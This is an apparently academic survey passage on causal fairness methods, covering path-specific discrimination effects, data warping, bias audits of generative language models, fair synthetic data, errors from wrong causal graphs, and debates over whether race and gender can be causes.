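Bothmann and colleagues argue that many current laws forbid disadvantage through any path, and they see no need to sort paths into fair and unfair ones. Nabi and Shpitser disagree and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". In their example, a strength test might be a fair reason to hire fewer women for construction but not for accounting.

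The best argument for removing every effect is that a feature can be relevant even when gender's influence on it is unacceptable. Career helps predict repayment, so a bank has a good reason to use it, and a model trained on warped data still does. Warping changes only the career level the bank enters for a particular woman. Showing that career is useful does not show that she should be disadvantaged by the norms or employers that held her back. Business necessity tends to merge the question of whether a feature is useful with the question of whether gender's influence on it is acceptable. The definition of a resolving variable keeps them separate because it depends on the second question.

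One argument for allowing some paths is that a correction changes a woman's record but not her circumstances. An applicant who cannot lift the materials on a building site still cannot lift them after an analyst warps her test result. In the income example, the warped prediction of 0.66 is based on an income of 41, but the woman has to make her payments from an income of 30. Nabi and Shpitser also quote an American court that asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Like the business necessity defence, this test allows some indirect effects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the path never matters.

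For the woman at career level 2, full warping raises the prediction by 0.16, while treating career as resolving raises it by only 0.04. Three-quarters of the correction therefore depends on the disagreement over whether to treat career as resolving. If the bank approves loans at 0.60, whether she gets a loan depends on it too.

Suppose two such women have identical records. One wanted a promotion, but her employer refused it because of her gender. The other turned down the same promotion because she preferred her current job. Full warping approves both loans, and treating career as resolving rejects both. Many people would want to correct only the first woman's career, but neither method can do that with these data. If the bank knew about the refusal, the analyst could add it to the graph as a mediator between gender and career and correct only that path. Better data would not settle every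 case, though, because the second woman's preference may come from social norms about women's work.

Department choice is harder for those who want to remove every effect of gender. In the earlier admissions model, some women who apply to the arts would have applied to science if they were men. Full warping would treat them as science applicants with an 80% chance of admission, even though they want places in a department that admits 10%. A defender of full warping could reply that each department makes its own decision, so the department is part of what is being decided and not a feature of the applicant. This avoids the absurd result, but it leaves gender's influence on department choice uncorrected, as Kilbertus and colleagues would leave it.

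Treating department choice as a resolving variable also has a weakness. The university decides how many places each department gets. If it gives fewer places to the subjects that women prefer, women will have a lower overall admission rate even if every department treats its applicants equally. That decision then deserves scrutiny, but comparing men and women within departments cannot reveal its effect.

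## Direct, indirect and spurious effects in generative models

A bank's credit model is given an applicant's age, career and income and predicts whether the applicant will repay. A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can also produce the rest of the record. If someone asks it for a profile of a 40-year-old woman who wants a loan, it has to supply her career, her income and whether she repays. If men repay more often than women in such profiles, the cause may be how the model relates income to repayment, or the incomes it gives women.

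*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) adapts the decomposition to generative models. In the real world, one mechanism (an equation with its noise) generates the outcome, another generates the mediators, and a third generates the protected attribute and confounders together. A generative model can replace all three, whereas a classifier replaces only the outcome mechanism.

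### Replacing one mechanism at a time

The method compares the gap in the model's output with the gap in the real world:

model's gap − real gap = change in direct part + change in indirect part + change in spurious part

All figures in this section are contributions to the gap, so the three parts sum to it. Plečko splits each change into three steps by replacing first the outcome mechanism, then the mechanisms of the mediators, and finally the mechanism of the attribute and confounders. For a classifier, the last two steps are always zero.

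In the credit score example, the real equations are M = A + 0.5C for income and Y = 2A + 3M + C for the score. Suppose a language model gets people's ages right but generates incomes and scores as if

M = 2A + 0.5C

Y = A + 2M + 1.5C

| Equations taken from the model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Score and income | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

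The model halves the direct effect but offsets this by exaggerating men's advantage in income, so an auditor who compared only the first and last gaps would wrongly conclude that it matches reality. If a bank used the same model to score real applicants, their real incomes would replace the generated ones and the gap would be 4, as the middle row shows.

The size of each step depends on the order. If the analyst replaced the income equation first, the indirect part would rise from 3 to 6 before falling to 4, so income would add 3 points instead of 2. Plečko uses a single order because a language model can continue from real ages and incomes, but the analyst would have to fit another model to the survey data to find real-world scores for incomes the language model generated.

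### Turning survey records into stories

Plečko applied the method to ten open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and three American surveys from 2023. The analyses of the first two surveys compare Black and Hispanic people with white people, one on monthly marijuana use and the other on diabetes. The analysis of the third compares women with men on having an income below $50,000. Each analysis included 8,192 people.

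For marijuana use, the confounders are age and sex and the mediators are education and income. Plečko had each model write short stories about individuals, with different facts supplied at each stage:

1. The prompt gives a real person's age, sex, race, education and income, and the model adds marijuana use.
2. The prompt gives only age, sex and race, and the model adds the rest.
3. The prompt says only that the person is an adult in the United States in 2023, and the model supplies everything.

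Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then read each story and chose the matching survey categories. A person checked 140 of these choices. About 5% of the stories were too vague to classify, and the person agreed with Llama on 96.4% of the rest.

The results for Google's Gemma 3 27B show how much the stage can matter. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means more marijuana use among minorities.

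| Mechanisms taken from Gemma | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Outcome | −1.8 | −1.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Outcome and mediators | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| All | −1.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Plečko concludes that Gemma encodes a stereotype about minorities and marijuana because the direct effect changes from −3.8 to a statistically significant 4.3. This conclusion holds for the second stage, but the direct effect is not significant in the other two stages. In the last stage, its margin of error is ±8.3 points, which is too wide to tell whether the stereotype is still there.

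Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B departs further from reality on diabetes. In the survey, the direct effect adds 5.7 points to minorities' risk and the indirect effect adds 2.7, while their younger age subtracts 5.2. When Qwen generates everything, the figures are −1.8, −6.3 and −1.6. Minorities' risk therefore goes from about 3 points higher than the majority's to almost 10 points lower. Replacing the outcome mechanism removes nearly all of the direct effect. The largest change in the indirect effect, −6.2 points, comes from replacing race, age and sex. This can change the indirect effect because the effect is an average over people, and Qwen may generate a different mix of people.

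Across the three surveys and three stages, Plečko compared 27 effects per model with their real counterparts. Each model exaggerated 15% to 44% of them and reversed 7% to 44%. These shares probably overstate the problem, because three of the nine real effects are too small to distinguish from zero, and chance alone could easily reverse or enlarge an effect that small. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers, so an audit of one model is a poor guide to the developer's other models.

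### Causally fair generation

A developer could try to correct a language model's mechanisms, but Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, bypass them. Their program works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and lists the characteristics it supplies and those it asks for.
2. The program estimates from survey data how these characteristics are distributed in the real population.
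3. It takes a causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which features make a path acceptable. The program then adapts the survey data with fairadapt.
5. It draws a record from the adapted data, instructs the language model to write a story with exactly those values, and checks the result.

The language model therefore does not affect a woman's education or salary and only describes them in text. This also means the method works on models whose internal parameters are secret.

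Users can make requests that run against the causal order, for example by giving a salary and asking for the person's sex. The program adapts the data first and only then estimates sex from salary. Okanović and colleagues prove that once all causal effects of A are gone,

P(A | C, M, Y) = P(A | C)

Once age is accounted for, a high salary then no longer makes the generated person more likely to be a man. The task is harder when a user supplies a real woman's education and asks for her salary. Gender may already have affected her education, so the program must either overwrite the education value or produce a record that combines her real education with a salary from the fair world.

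The experiments tested four open-weight models on the same three surveys and on a simulated population with known effects. The first test removed nothing and measured how closely the stories reproduced the real gaps in each final outcome, such as diabetes. With Llama 3 8B, the average error was 4.1 percentage points for an ordinary prompt and 0.6 for the new method. Including the correct probabilities in the prompt raised the error to 12.4 points. Evidently a model can be given the right statistics and still not generate people in those proportions.

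Removing all three effects reduced the average gap in final outcomes from 6.6 points to 0.5. The direct, indirect and spurious parts were each 0.4 or less, so the small gap did not come from large effects cancelling out. This is mostly evidence about fairadapt, since the stories repeated the assigned values about 99% of the time or more. The experiment also used only one random seed.

The results are less convincing when some paths are allowed. In the simulated population, the paper allows sex to affect salary through education and removes the other indirect effects. One of these is a path through employment that bypasses education and lowers women's salaries further. Removing it should have reduced the indirect effect, but the effect averaged 7.0 points before and 7.3 after. The paper attributes the remaining effect to the allowed paths, but its measure does not separate allowed from forbidden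 effects.

### Synthetic data with paths cut or preserved

Hospitals and statistical agencies sometimes publish synthetic records in place of real ones to protect privacy. Since they choose how to generate the records, they can also leave out unwanted causal paths. DECAF, an earlier generator, produces each column from its parents in a causal graph. To remove the arrow from gender to income, it uses a randomly drawn gender in the income equation instead of the person's own.

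In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) added such cuts to nine generators and ran them 2,520 times on the Adult and COMPAS data. They trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The table shows the Adult results for their new type of generator, causal diffusion, which learns each column by removing noise from it.

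| Paths cut | Gap in predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 points | 0.805 |
| Direct arrow only | 15.9 points | 0.805 |
| All that avoid permitted features | 3.9 points | 0.622 |
| All causal paths | 2.5 points | 0.493 |

Golob and colleagues report that causal diffusion produces the fairest data of the three types they tested. However, the AUC in the last row is no better than random guessing, which also has no gap. One possible reason for the low AUC is that the generator cut some indirect paths after the mediator instead of before it, which lost the differences among women that warping keeps. Generators based on tables of counts kept more accuracy when all paths were cut (0.640), but they also left a larger gap (10.3 points). The study did not measure direct and indirect effects separately, so it is unclear which of them the cuts removed.

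Other researchers want synthetic data to preserve the real effects. Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FairCauseSyn*, had a language model imitate the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They report that the synthetic data deviate from the real data by less than 10% on causal fairness measures. Their own figures contradict this:

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
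|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | −4.8 | 4.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Synthetic patients | −4.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −4.9 |

The direct effect is about right, but the indirect effect has vanished. Among the real patients, the indirect effect almost cancelled the direct effect, so without it the gap is four times as large.

A similar project, *FairTabGen* (2025), names the confounders and mediators in its prompt and tells the language model to mirror the examples "in causal fairness", but this instruction doesn't guarantee that the output will comply. *TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a generator from explicit equations, one for each variable in causal order, which an analyst can inspect and change.

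### From prompted stories to deployed systems

Few organisations use a language model to generate people's education and income, so Plečko's results are weak evidence about most deployed systems. They also cover no closed models, because querying them would have cost too much. Newer models may also behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen models on résumé screening and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations.

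Résumé screening is closer to real use. It is also simpler to analyse, because the applicant supplies the mediators and the model produces only a score, as a classifier does. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) gave eight models 60,800 artificial résumés based on American population statistics. They separated the indirect effect through education and experience from the indirect effect through names and addresses, and found patterns of discrimination that overall gaps did not reveal.

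In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) came close to testing for a direct effect by changing only the applicant's name. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In the rankings, the estimated effect of being listed first was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the data were insufficient to establish that the position effect was larger.

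The models also always ranked candidates as ties when they were identical except for their names, and when asked, nearly always described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They could interpret a story prompt that lists race next to marijuana use the same way. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models use more gender-neutral pronouns when a prompt draws attention to testing and gender.

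Even without such suspicion, a model's answers depend on how the question is asked. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models on basic facts about the American population, such as how marijuana use varies with age. On a scale where 0 matches an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, the best models scored 22 when asked about a person and 41 when asked for a probability. Rewording has a smaller effect. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), equivalent wordings changed 10.5% of the models' choices, but repeating the same prompt changed 6.3%.

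This matters because the stepwise method assumes that the outcome mechanism stays the same from one stage to the next. In the first stage, the prompt states a person's education and income, while in the second the model writes them into the story. If the mechanism were stable, people with the same age, sex, race, education and income would have the same rate of marijuana use in both stages. An analyst could check this with the stories Plečko generated, but Plečko reports no such comparison.

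Gemma's direct effect rose by 6.1 points when the model began to supply education and income. Plečko attributes the rise to these mediators, but some of it could come from the change in the prompt. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated conditional probabilities by presenting models with two statements together, and found that reversing their order changed the results.

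## What happens when the causal graph is wrong or incomplete

An analyst needs a causal graph to decompose a gap or warp data, and cannot confirm from data alone that the graph is right. Most tests of warping avoid this problem because the researchers simulate the data and give the analyst the correct graph, but a bank has to draw its own graph.

### Four assumptions

Decomposition and warping both need the right arrows, measurements of the important common causes, and enough comparable people in both groups. Warping also needs a person's rank to carry over from one group to the other. The credit score example shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Its equations are

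M = A + 0.5C

Y = 2A + 3M + C

where A is gender, C is age, M is income and Y is the score. The gap of 6 points consists of 2 direct points, 3 indirect and 1 spurious.

If gender affects applicants' ages, the correct split is 2 direct and 4 indirect points. Warping with a graph that omits this effect raises women's average score to 7.5, when it should reach 8.5. If gender does not affect age but the bank has no record of age, warping treats the whole gap as an effect of gender and raises the average to 8.5, a point too high.

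The partial warping example, in which men at career levels 2 and 3 earned 34 and 41 on average, can illustrate a lack of overlap. Suppose the data include no men below level 2, and a woman at level 0 earns 20. A straight line through the men's averages predicts that a man at her level would also earn 20, which implies that unequal pay has cost her nothing. A random forest cannot predict pay outside the range in its training data, so it predicts about 34, and unequal pay appears to have cost her 14. The data provide no basis for choosing between these estimates.

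Warping relies on a person's rank within their group, which can be misleading. In the earlier example, warping raised a woman's income from 0.8 to 1.8, which is 0.3 above the average for men her age. If the factors that raise women's pay are unrelated to those that raise men's, her rank among women doesn't help predict what she would earn as a man, and the best estimate is the men's average of 1.5. Warping would then set incomes too high for women who earn more than average and too low for the rest. Features such as occupation have no natural order, so the analyst has to invent one, and a different order leads to different warped values.

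### A missing arrow from gender to age

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann and colleagues repeated their simulation of loan applicants, but this time gender affected age and the analyst's graph left out that arrow. As a result, neither method corrected anyone's age.

| | Real data | Residual warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between men's and women's predictions | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
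| Range of the gap in the middle 95% of runs | 0.157 to 0.189 | 0.020 to 0.051 | 0.024 to 0.088 |
| Average shortfall in women's predictions compared with the FiND world | | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| Runs in which women's average correction did not differ detectably from the true one | | 6.9% | 0.6% |

Both methods reduced the gap to almost zero with the correct graph, but with the wrong one, a fifth of the gap remains after residual warping and a third after fairadapt. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that residual warping is slightly more robust. However, a method that followed the wrong graph perfectly would leave the whole effect of age in place, so the smaller gap may partly come from other errors that happen to offset that effect.

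Common fairness metrics would have given the bank little warning. The residual-warped data passed four of the five metrics on average, and women and men received favourable predictions at the same rate. The clearest sign of unfairness was that women who were bad risks received a favourable prediction 29% less often than men who were bad risks.

### A correct total with incorrect parts

In a similar test in *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues simulated 50 sets of 1,000 applicants. The arrow missing from the graph represents a strong effect, since the published equations imply an average age of about 22 for women and 49 for men.

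The paper splits the remainder of a privilege score into two parts. The general intercept, which is the same for everyone, is the difference between the average predictions of the real-world and warped-world models. The individual intercept is the rest. The table shows the average error in each estimate.

| | Residual warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege score | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| General intercept | −0.040 | −0.016 |
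| Individual intercept | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Loan size | −0.018 | −0.008 |
| Savings | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Sum of the four parts | −0.083 | −0.046 |

With residual warping, the total is almost exactly right on average, although every part is wrong. The errors in the parts do not add up to the error in the total, presumably because the true score has a fifth part, the disadvantage that reaches women through age. Subtracting the error in the total from the sum of the errors in the parts gives an estimate of this fifth part, which is −0.084 for residual warping and −0.083 for fairadapt. The close agreement supports this explanation. Residual warping spread nearly all of the missing part over the other four, but fairadapt spread only about half of it and so understated the total disadvantage by 3.7 percentage points.

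This can happen because the total is the difference between two predictions, while the parts depend on which arrows the analyst has drawn. But the errors may not cancel. In the earlier simulation, the same missing arrow left women's predictions 2.4 points too low after residual warping.

The confidence intervals were also misleading. With residual warping, the 90% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time for the total, but only 31.3% of the time for the general intercept. Bootstrapping could not reveal the problem, because the analyst used the same wrong graph for every resample. Bothmann and colleagues note that a program could search for the graph again in each resample. The intervals would then reflect some uncertainty about the arrows, but not a mistake that the search makes every time.

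The two intercepts together were about 8 points too negative. The main danger is that a bank could mistake such a large negative remainder for direct discrimination, when in this case the disadvantage came through age. The bank could at least have noticed that its female applicants were much younger, which would have shown that gender and age were associated, but not whether gender caused the age difference.

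### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can also leave the total right and the parts wrong. Suppose ambition (H) is equally common among women and men and raises both income and the credit score:

M = A + 0.5C + H

Y = 2A + 3M + C + 2H

The bank does not measure ambition. Among people of the same age and gender, those with higher incomes tend to be more ambitious, so income gets credit for some of ambition's effect. If ambition accounts for half of the variation in income within such a group, the bank's regression finds

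Y = A + 4M + 0.5C

The total effect of gender is still 5 points, but the bank divides it into 1 direct point and 4 indirect points instead of the correct 2 and 3. Full warping still raises a woman's score by the correct 5 points. A bank that wanted to remove only the direct effect would correct just 1 of the 2 points.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. Replace the 2 in front of H with an unknown number b. The regression then understates the direct effect by b/2, so if it finds a direct effect of 1 point,

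true direct effect = 1 + b/2

The direct effect disappears only if b is −2, which would mean that ambition lowers scores among people with the same income. If the bank finds this implausible, it can be more confident that there is a direct effect. A fuller analysis would also vary how strongly ambition affects income.

Ai's study of students with ADHD used the same reasoning, with measured variables such as sex as benchmarks, but someone still has to judge what strength is plausible.

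### Bounds instead of a single number

In partial identification, the analyst finds the range of answers that fit both the data and the assumptions, without having to guess at the hidden cause. The university admissions records, for example, fitted one model in which the 14-point gap was entirely indirect and another in which it was entirely direct. Unless the analyst can rule out a hidden common cause of department choice and admission, the range for the direct effect must include both 0 and 14 points.

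Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, turn this idea into a program for data with a limited number of categories:

1. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference tests which variables are independent of one another and finds the graphs that fit the results. It allows for hidden common causes.
2. The researchers discard graphs that contradict what they already know, such as one in which a criminal record changes a person's race.
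3. For each remaining graph, the program repeatedly draws a complete causal model that fits the data and calculates the effect in that model.
4. It sorts the results and reports the range that contains the middle 95%.

The third step is possible, even though a hidden cause could be anything, because Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of hidden types is enough to represent every possibility that matters for the data and the effect. If hidden causes link four yes-or-no variables, each hidden cause needs only 2⁴ + 1 = 17 types.

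They tested the program on 50,000 simulated records, and the ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. They then applied it to COMPAS, counting a risk score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows how many percentage points each effect adds to the gap in high scores.

| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
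| Over 30 with under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men with women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The effects of race are zero because the graph has no causal path from race to the score, not because they were estimated to be zero. The algorithm had left some arrows undecided, and the researchers settled them using background knowledge. Plečko and Bareinboim used a graph that allowed direct and indirect effects of race, and they attributed most of the gap between non-white and white defendants to those effects. The groups and variables differ somewhat between the two analyses, but the choice of arrows matters far more here than the narrow range of 23.5 to 27.7 suggests.

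Rho and colleagues also describe the spurious effect as the change in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been Black, but in their own graph, changing someone's race would not change the score. Their better argument for calling the effect unfair is that an algorithm may, for example, infer where defendants live and use that against Black defendants, even if race itself has no causal effect.

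The results for age are less clear than they look. Both direct effects that the paper calculates within an age group suggest that being over 30 lowers the chance of a high score. The average effect along the same path for everyone ranges from −0.4 to 9.8 points, which mostly suggests the opposite, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The program's range gives a weaker guarantee than a worst-case bound. When several models fit the data equally well, the program's starting assumptions determine how often it draws each one, and therefore which values fall within the middle 95%. An analyst who wants something closer to the worst case can report the lowest and highest results instead. More data would remove chance errors, but the range would stay wide wherever several models still fit equally well.

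### When only some arrows are known

Data can sometimes show which way an arrow points. If gender and education are unrelated overall but related among people with the same test score, both probably influence the score. In other cases the data cannot determine the direction, because an arrow from career to income and one from income to career can produce the same association. A search for the causal graph therefore often leaves some links without a direction.

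With many variables, the search needs a large number of statistical tests, and their errors accumulate. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters and searching only for links between clusters. In an example about hiring for physically demanding work, gender and nationality form one cluster, two physical test scores another, and two medical results a third, while education forms its own cluster. The analyst does not need to know how the variables within a cluster affect one another.

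The method aims for interventional fairness. If x is a set of physical test scores that the employer may use, and a and a′ are two combinations of gender and nationality, the condition is

P(Ŷ | A set to a, scores set to x) = P(Ŷ | A set to a′, scores set to x)

In other words, if everyone had the same physical test scores, changing their gender or nationality would not change the distribution of predictions.

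To check this with ordinary data, the analyst has to adjust for the right clusters, and these depend on the directions of the unknown arrows. Chikahara lists the possible adjustment sets and trains a model to minimise

prediction error + λ × largest unfairness under any of the sets

Suppose two sets are possible, and a model's measured unfairness is 2 with one and 5 with the other. Training penalises the larger value, 5. At least one of the possible sets is valid for the true graph, so if the largest unfairness is zero, the model is fair whichever graph is true. In practice, the penalty only pushes the largest unfairness towards zero, and the model may lose accuracy by guarding against graphs that are wrong.

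This guarantee holds only if the features have no hidden common causes, the arrows between clusters form no cycles, and effects do not cancel out exactly. The university that favoured women within departments but admitted both sexes at the same rate breaks the last condition. A standard search would find no overall relation between gender and admission, so it would delete the arrow that represents the discrimination. Chikahara reports that the method remained useful in experiments where its assumptions failed, but the guarantee no longer applied.

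Interventional fairness also concerns groups, not individuals. It does not estimate what a particular woman would have earned or divide her disadvantage among the paths in the causal graph.

### Labels in place of arrows

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, correct the data without drawing or searching for a graph. The analyst instead sorts the features into four kinds:

- sensitive, such as gender
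- inadmissible, such as proxies for gender
- admissible, which is another name for resolving variables
- other features, which have no bearing on the sensitive ones

The program then adjusts the records to match the distribution

P(all features) × P(Y | admissible and other features)

The first factor keeps the relations among the features as they are, and the second makes the outcome depend only on features the analyst has approved. In an example about manual labour, employers prefer men regardless of strength. CausalPre changes who gets hired but keeps the real variation in strength among women and men. According to Zheng and colleagues, some earlier methods might instead change the records so that every woman appears weak and every man strong.

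Estimating the first factor is difficult because 20 features with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations. CausalPre therefore groups closely related features into small, overlapping sets and combines the sets' distributions.

The guarantee, called justifiable fairness, allows sensitive features to affect the prediction only through admissible ones, and it holds even if the analyst also fixes any of the other features. It applies to any model that closely reproduces the probabilities in the corrected data. The proof assumes that the data fit some causal graph of the recorded features, though nobody has to draw it.

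Labelling the features still requires causal knowledge. If an analyst labels postcode as an "other" feature but race affects where people live, race can influence the outcome through postcode, and the guarantee fails.

The guarantee also does not limit how much influence passes through an admissible feature. If income is admissible in the credit score example, it could partly act as a proxy for gender, as it did when the bank deleted gender and refitted its model. Treating income as admissible also leaves a woman's income unchanged, whereas warping would correct it.

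### More than two groups

Most studies so far compare two groups, often by merging several into one. If a protected attribute has more than two values, an analyst can warp each group separately towards the same reference group, an extension Bothmann and colleagues call straightforward. Merging the groups first can misplace the correction.

Suppose white applicants' incomes are spread evenly between 30 and 50. A second group has the same incomes, and a third, equally large group earns between 10 and 30. An analyst merges the second and third groups into "non-white" and warps them together:

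| | Real income | Rank among non-white applicants | Warped income | Correct income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle earner in the second group | 40 | 75% | 45 | 40 |
| Middle earner in the third group | 20 | 25% | 35 | 40 |

The analyst gives an increase to someone who has no disadvantage and too small an increase to someone who has one, but the average for the merged group is still correct.

### Race and gender together

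Bothmann and colleagues analysed law students' race and gender separately because existing correction methods could not handle several attributes at once. Separate analyses can miss a disadvantage that affects mainly one combination of race and gender. For example, average scores might be 10 for white men, 8 for white women and Black men, and 3 for Black women.

Warping for gender within each race raises Black women from 3 to 8, the level of Black men. Warping for race within each gender also raises them to 8, the level of white women. Neither raises them to 10, the level of white men, and adding both increases of 5 to their original score would overshoot it, giving 13. An analyst can bring Black women to 10 by treating the four combinations of race and gender as separate groups and warping the other three towards white men. Even then, the 7-point disadvantage of Black women cannot be divided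 uniquely between race and gender, because whichever attribute the analyst corrects first accounts for 5 points and the other for 2.

Each added attribute also makes the groups smaller. The law school data include only 1,343 Black students, and dividing them by gender leaves fewer people in each group for estimating ranks. Chikahara's method accepts several attributes at once, as long as each has a limited number of values. To save computation, it compares each group's predictions with a shared average distribution instead of with every other group's predictions. Two genders and three nationalities make six groups, so this takes six comparisons instead of fifteen.

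### Continuous attributes

Age can itself be a protected attribute, and then there are no natural groups. Rho and colleagues divided defendants at 30, which puts people of 29 and 31 in different groups and people of 31 and 65 in the same one. An analyst could instead choose a reference age a* and extend the rank formula. For someone of age a with income m, the warped income m′ satisfies

P(M ≤ m′ | A=a*) = P(M ≤ m | A=a)

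Warping income to a reference age requires a model of how the whole distribution of income changes with age, since few people share any exact age. The result also depends heavily on the reference age. Suppose average income is 35 at age 30, 50 at age 40 and 40 at age 60, with the same spread at each age. A 60-year-old who earns 45 would have a warped income of 55 with a reference age of 40, but only 40 with a reference age of 30. Both corrections remove the effect of age equally well, but the second lowers her income. Bothmann and colleagues leave continuous attributes to future work.

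## Whether race or gender can be treated as a cause, and whether the law permits the correction

Decomposition and warping both rely on graphs in which arrows leave the protected attribute. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this misunderstands what race is. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy wears make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Researchers do something similar when they change the name on a job application. Her objection is that skin colour and names are only signs of race, not that experimenters cannot change a person's race. Slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs and housing created the racial categories Americans use, and these histories are part of what the categories mean, so nobody can switch race on its own and keep the rest of the person the same.

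### Catholics and earlobes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this argument to causal graphs and to gender. They distinguish causes from constituents. A stone that breaks a window is a cause and comes before its effect. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it.

Their main comparison is with religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Causal models assume modularity, which means that an analyst can change one mechanism without changing the others. The graph therefore implies that all Catholics could go to synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. This is a problem only when the change applies to Catholicism as a whole, because one Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing what being Catholic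 means.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think gender is similar. The usual graph of the Berkeley admissions case has an arrow from gender to department choice. But they call mathematics "a male-y thing" because the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. In a world where both sexes chose the same departments, gender would mean something else, and its direct effect on admission might differ too.

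They also argue that the indirect effects explain why the direct effect matters. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would not resemble sex discrimination, because earlobes do not affect a person's place in society. It would resemble sex discrimination if schools and employers also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics.

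This explains well why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong, but it is a less convincing reason not to measure it. If a university lowers every woman's chance of admission by 14 percentage points, the size of that effect doesn't depend on why the practice is wrong. The objection has more force against claims about a whole society without gender effects, including claims about the FiND world.

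### Perceptions, dates and components

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection in four steps:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.
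4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

Most replies replace race with something easier to change. The statisticians Greiner and Rubin, for example, propose studying the decision maker's perception of race. In one experiment that fits this approach, researchers randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to job applications, and the applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

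Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that perceiving race also changes how people perceive everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches. When a woman in a pointed hat waves a stick, onlookers see a witch casting a spell, but when a woman in a flat hat does the same, they see someone talking to herself. An experimenter who says that only the hat differed misses most of what the onlookers saw. The paper cites a study in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. Other studies found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about income and criminal records.

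Such beliefs are a problem for researchers who adjust for criminal records to isolate the effect of race. If a prosecutor's beliefs about criminality are part of perceiving someone as Black, the adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. They may still have a good reason to adjust, for instance because they think prosecutors may fairly consider a record. That reason is a moral view about who deserves equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to experiments as such, but they want researchers to state and defend that view.

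Studying perceptions also helps specify when the imagined change happens. Suppose gender changes when a loan officer opens the file. The applicant's career and income are already settled, so in the credit score example only the direct 2 points can change. If gender changes at birth, income can change too, and the effect is 5 points. Both are effects of gender, and a graph without dates does not show which one the analyst means. Dating the change removes this ambiguity, but it does not answer the constitutive objection to a change at birth, because someone who lived as a man from birth would differ from the woman in countless ways.

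Sen and Wasow, two political scientists, instead divide race into components and hold that discrimination occurs if any component causes worse treatment. Components such as neighbourhood are easier to change than race, but they can affect treatment for reasons other than race. A lender that charges more in areas prone to flooding responds to the neighbourhood, but calling that a response to race would require a further argument.

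### Race as a summary of other facts

Mossé and colleagues find these replies inadequate and reject the assumption that race and its constituents must appear in the same model. They use two models at different levels of detail, an idea they illustrate with a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can change the object's colour from red to blue without changing its shade, but red is still a legitimate cause as long as every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird.

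Race can be a summary of detailed social facts, and a change in race is then always a change in some of those facts. The analyst has to list which facts belong to race and which are separate. This list, called an alignment, is partly a moral judgement. If different ways of changing the facts have different effects, "the effect of race" is ambiguous until the analyst chooses among those ways.

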